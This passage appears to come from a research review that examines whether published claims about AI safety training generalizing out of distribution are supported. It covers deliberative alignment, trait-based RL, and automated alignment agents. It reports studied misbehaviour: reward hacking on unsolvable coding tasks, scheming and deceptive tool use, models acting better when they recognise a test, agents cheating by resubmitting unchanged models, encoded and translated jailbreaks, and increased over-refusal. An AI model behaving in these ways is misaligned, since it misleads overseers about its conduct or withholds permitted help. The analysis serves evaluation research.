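Indirect requests can still get harmful help, so their softer wording doesn't show that Gemma was right to answer them or that the guard was right to let them through. Karne checked the 344 requests that Gemma refused in blunt wording but answered in a softer one. For 86% of them, two automated graders both rated at least one answer as harmful help with the original request. Human annotators checked 200 of the answers and rated nearly all of them harmful.

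Averaged over the four guards, recall was higher on requests Gemma refused than on those it answered in each of eight harm categories, by a factor of 1.13 to 1.88. So the overall gap can't be due only to Gemma answering milder kinds of harm that guards also flag less often, though severity could still vary within a category.

These results apply to one pairing of guard and model, so a developer who changes the model has to measure them again. Qwen3-32B answered 482 of the indirect requests, and gpt-oss-safeguard did about equally well on those as on the ones Qwen3-32B refused. Ordinary recall is still useful to a company that sells a guard without knowing which model it will protect.

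### The category is the unit of sampling

Suppose a researcher holds out six harm categories in turn, tests each with 200 prompts, and finds harmful-response rates of 2%, 4%, 5%, 8%, 20% and 45%. The mean is 14%. Treating the 1,200 prompts as one random sample gives a 95% margin of error of

*1.96 × √(0.14 × 0.86 / 1,200) ≈ 0.02*,

or plus or minus 2 points. That is a fair margin for these six categories. But the purpose of a holdout is to learn about harms outside the test, and for that the researcher has six observations. The standard deviation of the six rates is 16.5 points, so the margin is

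*2.57 × 16.5 / √6 ≈ 17 points*.

The multiplier is 2.57 instead of 1.96 because six observations give only a rough estimate of how much categories vary. The interval runs from −3% to 31%. A rate can't be negative, so the formula is only approximate for data this uneven. The formula also treats the categories as a random sample of possible harms, but a designer chose them from a taxonomy.

More prompts per category would hardly help. With 2,000 instead of 200, the first margin would shrink to about 0.6 points, but the second would stay near 17. To bring the second down to 5 points, the researcher would need about 44 categories that vary as much as these. AILuminate's 12,000 official prompts cover only 12 categories.

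The 17-point uncertainty applies to an average over many categories. A developer needs a wider interval to predict how the model will do on the next unforeseen harm, because a single category can be far from the average. Replacing 1/√6 with √(1 + 1/6) in the same formula gives 46 points, so the rate could plausibly be from 0% to 60%. Researchers should publish the rate for every category, since the 45% is more useful to a developer than the mean.

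The same mistake can occur with benchmarks. Karne reports that one retrained guard caught an average of 55% of harmful prompts on 24 unseen benchmarks, with an interval of 53% to 57% from resampling individual requests. But 21 of the 24 are variants of a single benchmark that translate, encode or reword its requests, so for a claim about new sources, the effective sample size is closer to four than to 24.

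## Published claims and the holdouts behind them

When researchers report that safety training "generalizes out of distribution", the test may have involved new harms, or only familiar harms in a new language. The abstract often doesn't reveal which, so a reader has to take six questions to the methods section and appendices:

1. What exactly do the researchers claim?
2. What did they keep out of training?
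3. What did the training and test data still share?
4. Did test results influence the training or the choice of model?
5. Who built, ran and graded the test?
6. What is the strongest statement the evidence supports?

OpenAI and Anthropic have published several prominent claims that safety training generalizes. Some are about refusals and others are about a model's own conduct, such as whether it deceives users, but the same questions apply to both.

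### Deliberative alignment

*Deliberative Alignment* (Guan, Joglekar and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI taught its o-series models to recall written safety policies and reason about them before answering. The method has a supervised stage and a reinforcement-learning stage, much like the later method for GPT-5. The supervised examples include reasoning that cites the relevant policy.

The researchers claim that this improves generalization to unfamiliar situations. To test this, they trained three versions of an o1-mini variant with a reduced training setup: one with no safety training, one with all the safety data, and one with the safety data minus any non-English or encoded examples. They tried 250 forbidden requests, each in several encodings, and counted a request as a failure unless the model refused every encoded version. They also tried jailbreaks translated into other languages.

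| Training | Passed, encoded requests | Refused, translated jailbreaks |
|---|---|---|
| No safety data | 65% | 44% |
| Safety data without non-English or encoded examples | 97% | 69% |
| All safety data | 95% | 68% |

This holdout is well designed because it includes all three versions needed to calculate the share of the benefit that carries over. That share is 32/30 = 1.07 for encodings and 25/24 = 1.04 for languages, so removing the examples made no measurable difference. But even the version with all the safety data failed to refuse 32% of the translated jailbreaks.

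The experiment held out a tactic and a set of languages, but no harm categories. The models had also seen encoded and non-English text in pretraining and in later training unrelated to safety, so they could read the requests. Encoding may be an unusually easy held-out tactic for a model that reasons, because the model can decode the request, which it can't do with persuasion or role play. In one published example, o1 decodes a request in its reasoning and then considers the plain version, which looks like any other harmful request.

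Both tests count refusals, but neither includes harmless requests in code or in other languages. This matters because Guan and colleagues found, in another experiment with the same reduced setup, that safety training increased over-refusal.

Holding out a harm category would be harder with this method because the researchers would have to remove the category's prompts, its detailed policy, and its summary, which appears in the text used for every other category. The trained model's reasoning referred to the right policy for 75% of requests that called for a refusal, compared with 27% without safety training. A model with no policy to recall might fall back on general principles, but the experiment didn't test this.

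The full o1 model also did far better than GPT-4o on StrongREJECT, a jailbreak benchmark. When each request was tested with the most effective tenth of 35 jailbreak techniques, o1 scored 0.88 and GPT-4o scored 0.37. Human reviewers got similar results, so the automatic grading was probably sound. However, o1 and GPT-4o differ in much more than their safety data, and this comparison held nothing out. Guan and colleagues present better generalization as a hypothesis for the result, which is fair.

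At most, the evidence supports the claim that safety training without encoded or non-English examples protected a reduced version of o1-mini against encoded and translated requests about as well as training with those examples.

### Training on health and testing on code

In *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026), Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues at OpenAI make the broader claim that rewarding good behaviour in one domain improves behaviour in unrelated ones. They had a language model write conversations that test 15 traits, such as truthfulness and corrigibility (staying open to correction and shutdown), in 12 domains, including health, law and engineering. They then trained one model with ordinary reinforcement learning and gave another the same amount of training, but with 5% of the data replaced by these conversations.

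The average score rose from 0.406 to 0.607 on new conversations written to test seven of the traits, which is close to a same-source test. The second model did better on 44 of 53 separately built evaluations, with an average gain of 9.1 percentage points across the 53. After correction for the number of comparisons, 30 improvements and 3 declines were statistically significant.

The better test of generalization used only health conversations for the 5%. Jagadeesh and colleagues scored this model on 19 evaluations unrelated to health, and it beat the ordinary model on 17, by an average of 11.3 points. On coding tasks that can't be solved honestly, its score for not cheating rose from 0.136 to 0.400. When they instead left health and science out of the trait conversations, the model still improved on health evaluations.

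This is a strong holdout of domains. The two models shared 95% of their training, so the comparison isolates the effect of the other 5%. The researchers also trained a model on the many-domain conversations with a reward for general helpfulness instead of the traits. That model didn't improve significantly on any of ten evaluations, while the one rewarded for the traits improved on seven. The reward therefore seems to matter more than the conversations, although the health-only model had no such control.

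The traits, however, were not held out. One of the 15 is "constraint-honest pragmatism", which means pursuing the real goal without quietly breaking the rules. This is nearly the opposite of reward hacking, in which a model exploits a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the task. A model could learn this trait from health conversations and then apply it to code. Jagadeesh and colleagues acknowledge that training and tests may share such tendencies and consider this part of their hypothesis. The hypothesis is reasonable, but it concerns rewarded traits in new settings. To test whether the model would also acquire traits that nobody rewarded, a researcher could remove every honesty-related trait from training and then test for deception.

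The researchers also knew the field's tests when they designed the training. They began by comparing 13 OpenAI models on 33 alignment evaluations, and they chose traits that reflect recurring concerns in the alignment literature. The tests were therefore less independent of the training than an outside team's tests would have been, though nothing suggests that the researchers tuned the training to particular tests.

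Refusals also increased, from 13.2% to 23.9% on the alignment evaluations and from 1.5% to 2.7% on everyday chats. To check whether this explained the gains, the researchers looked only at prompts that neither model refused. The trait-trained model still did better on 19 of 20 evaluations, by an average of 11 points, so refusals don't explain all of the improvement. But that average overstates the improvement on outside tests. Scores rose by an average of 20 points on the seven evaluations built around the training traits, but by only 6 on the other 13, five of which changed by less than 2 points.

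The error bars cover variation between test samples, not between training runs. The trait-trained model also scored 7.1 points higher on SWE-Bench Pro, a software-engineering benchmark. Jagadeesh and colleagues present this as reassurance that capability didn't suffer, but it is a surprisingly large gain from conversations about beneficial conduct. The gain may mean the two runs differed partly by chance, and repeating both would help settle the question.

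The title also refers to persistence, meaning whether good behaviour survives attempts to undo it. In one test, the researchers began each conversation with a prompt that steered the model towards bad medical advice. This lowered the ordinary model's average score across five health and mental-health evaluations by 0.251, and the trait-trained model's by 0.119. The comparison is fair because both models had the same amount of training, but the trait-trained model's training domains included health.

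The evidence on harmful retraining comes from a weaker comparison. After further training on bad medical advice, the trait-trained model's score on a set of alignment questions fell by 0.07, while another model's fell by 0.46. The researchers point out that ordinary reinforcement learning might have given the same protection, because the second model had none of this reinforcement learning.

The evidence supports the claim that a small amount of health training that rewarded certain traits improved an OpenAI model's measured conduct outside health. It doesn't establish that the model would resist misconduct unrelated to those traits.

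### When a model recognizes the test

A model may behave better when it recognizes that someone is testing it. Keeping the test out of training doesn't prevent this, because a new scenario can still look like a test.

Suppose a model misbehaves in 20% of cases when it doesn't recognize a test and in 2% when it does. Before training, it recognizes 30% of test scenarios, so its measured rate is

*0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 2% = 14.6%*.

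If training merely teaches it to recognize 80% of the scenarios, the measured rate falls to

*0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 2% = 5.6%*.

The improvement looks large, but in real use, where there is no test to recognize, the model still misbehaves 20% of the time.

This confound is especially serious for scheming, in which a model pursues its own goals while pretending to cooperate. *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, a 2025 paper by researchers at Apollo Research and OpenAI, examined deliberative alignment as a remedy. Jagadeesh and colleagues cite it as evidence that models may pursue subversive goals or deliberately underperform while appearing aligned. A model that behaves well only when it suspects a test would fit this description.

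Two of the anti-scheming study's evaluations also served as outside tests of trait training. On the anti-scheming evaluation, the rate of misaligned behaviour was 68.0% for the model with ordinary training and 39.4% for the trait-trained model. On the evaluation for deceptive use of tools, the rates were 91.3% and 67.8%. These figures measure the effect of trait training, not how well the 2025 anti-scheming training worked.

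Refusals may account for much of the first difference. The trait-trained model refused 37.4% of the anti-scheming prompts, compared with 27.3% for the other model. On prompts that neither refused, their alignment scores were almost identical, at 0.551 and 0.549. Refusing a suspicious scenario may be good behaviour, but it is weak evidence of how the model would act once it had started a task.

To address test recognition, Jagadeesh and colleagues looked separately at the 16 of their 53 evaluations that use data from real users. The trait-trained model did better on 14 of them, but the average gain across all 16 was only 3.6 points. The overall average of 9.1 implies a gain of about 11.5 points on the other 37. Test recognition could explain some of this difference, but the real-user evaluations may also measure different behaviour or leave less room for improvement. The data support the researchers'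 conclusion that the gains probably aren't just an artefact of benchmarks, although recognition may contribute to them.

A more direct check would use two versions of each scenario, one realistic and one obviously artificial. If training helped only on the artificial version, the model would probably be recognizing the test. Researchers can also compare how often the model mentions being tested in its reasoning before and after training, although it may recognize a test without mentioning it.

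### Automated researchers

Chen, Wen and Kirchner reported in *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026) that AI agents could invent training methods that fix ten kinds of failure, including jailbreaks, deception and sycophancy. For each failure, five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 proposed methods, trained a small open model with each for about 30 minutes, and saw its scores on three to five benchmarks. The agents tried 44 to 221 methods per failure.

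The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

*(score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)*.

If a model's score rises from 0.6 to 0.9, the method has closed 0.3/0.4 = 75% of the gap to 1.0. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these shares across benchmarks, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. This discourages methods that do well on one benchmark and neglect the rest. That was sensible, because methods optimized for a single benchmark didn't generalize in a separate experiment.

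The agents worked to raise their scores on these benchmarks, so those scores can't establish generalization. To test generalization, Chen, Wen and Kirchner used a held-out benchmark for each failure, larger models, and Petri, a tool in which one AI model invents scenarios to provoke misbehaviour and a judge scores the conversation. The table shows how well they separated each test from the agents' search.

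| Test | How the results influenced the search | Independence |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out benchmark, method with the highest search score | Not at all | Strong |
| Held-out benchmark, larger models | The researchers had used the small model's scores on this benchmark to choose among the leading methods | Partial |
| Petri, ten main experiments | Not at all | Strong |
| Petri, experiments on larger open models and an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 | The agents optimized for Petri scores | None |

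The separation in the main experiments is better than in most studies of this kind. The method with the highest search score beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark for all ten failures, and the methods chosen for the final test improved Petri scores in almost every case. The paper acknowledges that the held-out benchmark became a validation set once the researchers used it to choose a method, and that Petri was the real test.

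The Claude experiment is much weaker evidence. Agents based on Claude Sonnet 5 tried more than 50 training datasets on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8. Training on the best one produced a Petri score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. Since the agents had optimized for this measure, the gap might be wider on an unrelated test.

The tests were deliberately close to the training problem. According to an appendix to the revised version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, each held-out benchmark had to involve the same mechanism as the benchmarks used in the search. The researchers count lying under pressure and lying on instruction as different mechanisms, so they wouldn't use one to test a fix for the other. Their Petri scenarios follow the same rule. For power seeking and privacy, the held-out test was another part of a benchmark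 that the agents had optimized for. The jailbreak test held out tactics by using an unfamiliar family of attacks.

The operating system kept the held-out test files away from the agents, and a monitor checked that their methods used no benchmark data. But the agents could search the web, and several of the held-out benchmarks are public, so the agents may have known something about them. Chen and colleagues found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In 26 of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. Chen and colleagues reported no methods from the cheating attempts, but they caution that their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection.

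The claim about side effects was too strong at first. In its announcement, Anthropic said the fixes worked "without degrading capabilities", and the first version of the paper said much the same. The revised abstract says the methods "largely" preserve capability. The paper's appendix reports that instruction-following scores fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. The methods still passed the capability check because it rejects only drops larger than about 11 to 13 points, depending on the case.

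Any one of the ten drops could be chance, but all ten together probably aren't. If rises and falls were equally likely and independent, ten falls out of ten would happen about once in 1,000 tries. The cases share test prompts and some models, so the true odds are less extreme. The check also contains no harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, so it could miss over-refusal in the jailbreak experiment. For the larger models, the researchers rejected methods that increased over-refusal or made the models recognize tests more often.

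A few months earlier, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) published a general criticism of this kind of research, *Automated alignment is harder than you think*. They argue that automated research could convince people that a dangerous model is safe, even if the agents aren't trying to deceive anyone. Agents that share weights and training data may make the same mistakes, and people may find those mistakes harder to spot than human ones. Chen and colleagues reply that their problem is safer to automate because benchmarks chosen in advance, rather than open-ended human judgement, decide whether a fix works.

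The reply is convincing for the ten failures they measured, but people still need to judge whether good scores on those benchmarks mean that a model is safe. The agents, the monitor and the Petri judge were all Claude models, so they could share mistakes. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents have no benchmark to work on when a failure is unknown. The revised title fits the evidence better because it specifies "well-characterized" failures. Automated agents can find training methods that reduce a known failure in new scenarios, though the trained models follow instructions somewhat less well.

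### The claims compared

The developers of the methods ran most of these tests themselves. The table lists the recent claims first, then studies described in earlier sections.

| Study | Kept out of training | Still shared | Strongest supported statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guan and colleagues, deliberative alignment | Encoded and non-English safety examples | All harm categories and policies | Protection carried over to encoded and translated requests |
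| Jagadeesh and colleagues, health-only training | Trait conversations outside health | The rewarded traits | Rewarding these traits in health improved conduct elsewhere |
| Anti-scheming study's evaluations, as used by Jagadeesh and colleagues | The evaluations themselves | Related traits, such as honesty | Misaligned behaviour was less common, partly because of refusals and possibly test recognition |
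| Chen and colleagues, main experiments | Held-out benchmarks and Petri scenarios | The mechanism of each failure | Agents found fixes for known failures that worked in new scenarios |
| *Constitutional Classifiers*, later system | Some attack techniques | Chemical weapons as the subject | The classifiers blocked most unfamiliar disguises of a known harm |
| Del Pinal and colleagues, ethical personas | Harm categories, with two pairings screened for overlap | The constitution | Much of the protection carried over in one small model |
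| Liu and colleagues, guardrail policies | A financial policy, except for validation examples | General safety concepts | Varying the policy in training helped guards apply a new one |
| WildJailbreak, when used for both training and testing | Individual prompts | Generator, harms and tactics | The model can handle more prompts of the same kind |
| Young, Qwen3Guard's drop on new prompts | New prompts, written for the study | Unknown | The guard did worse on prompts that were both newer and harder |
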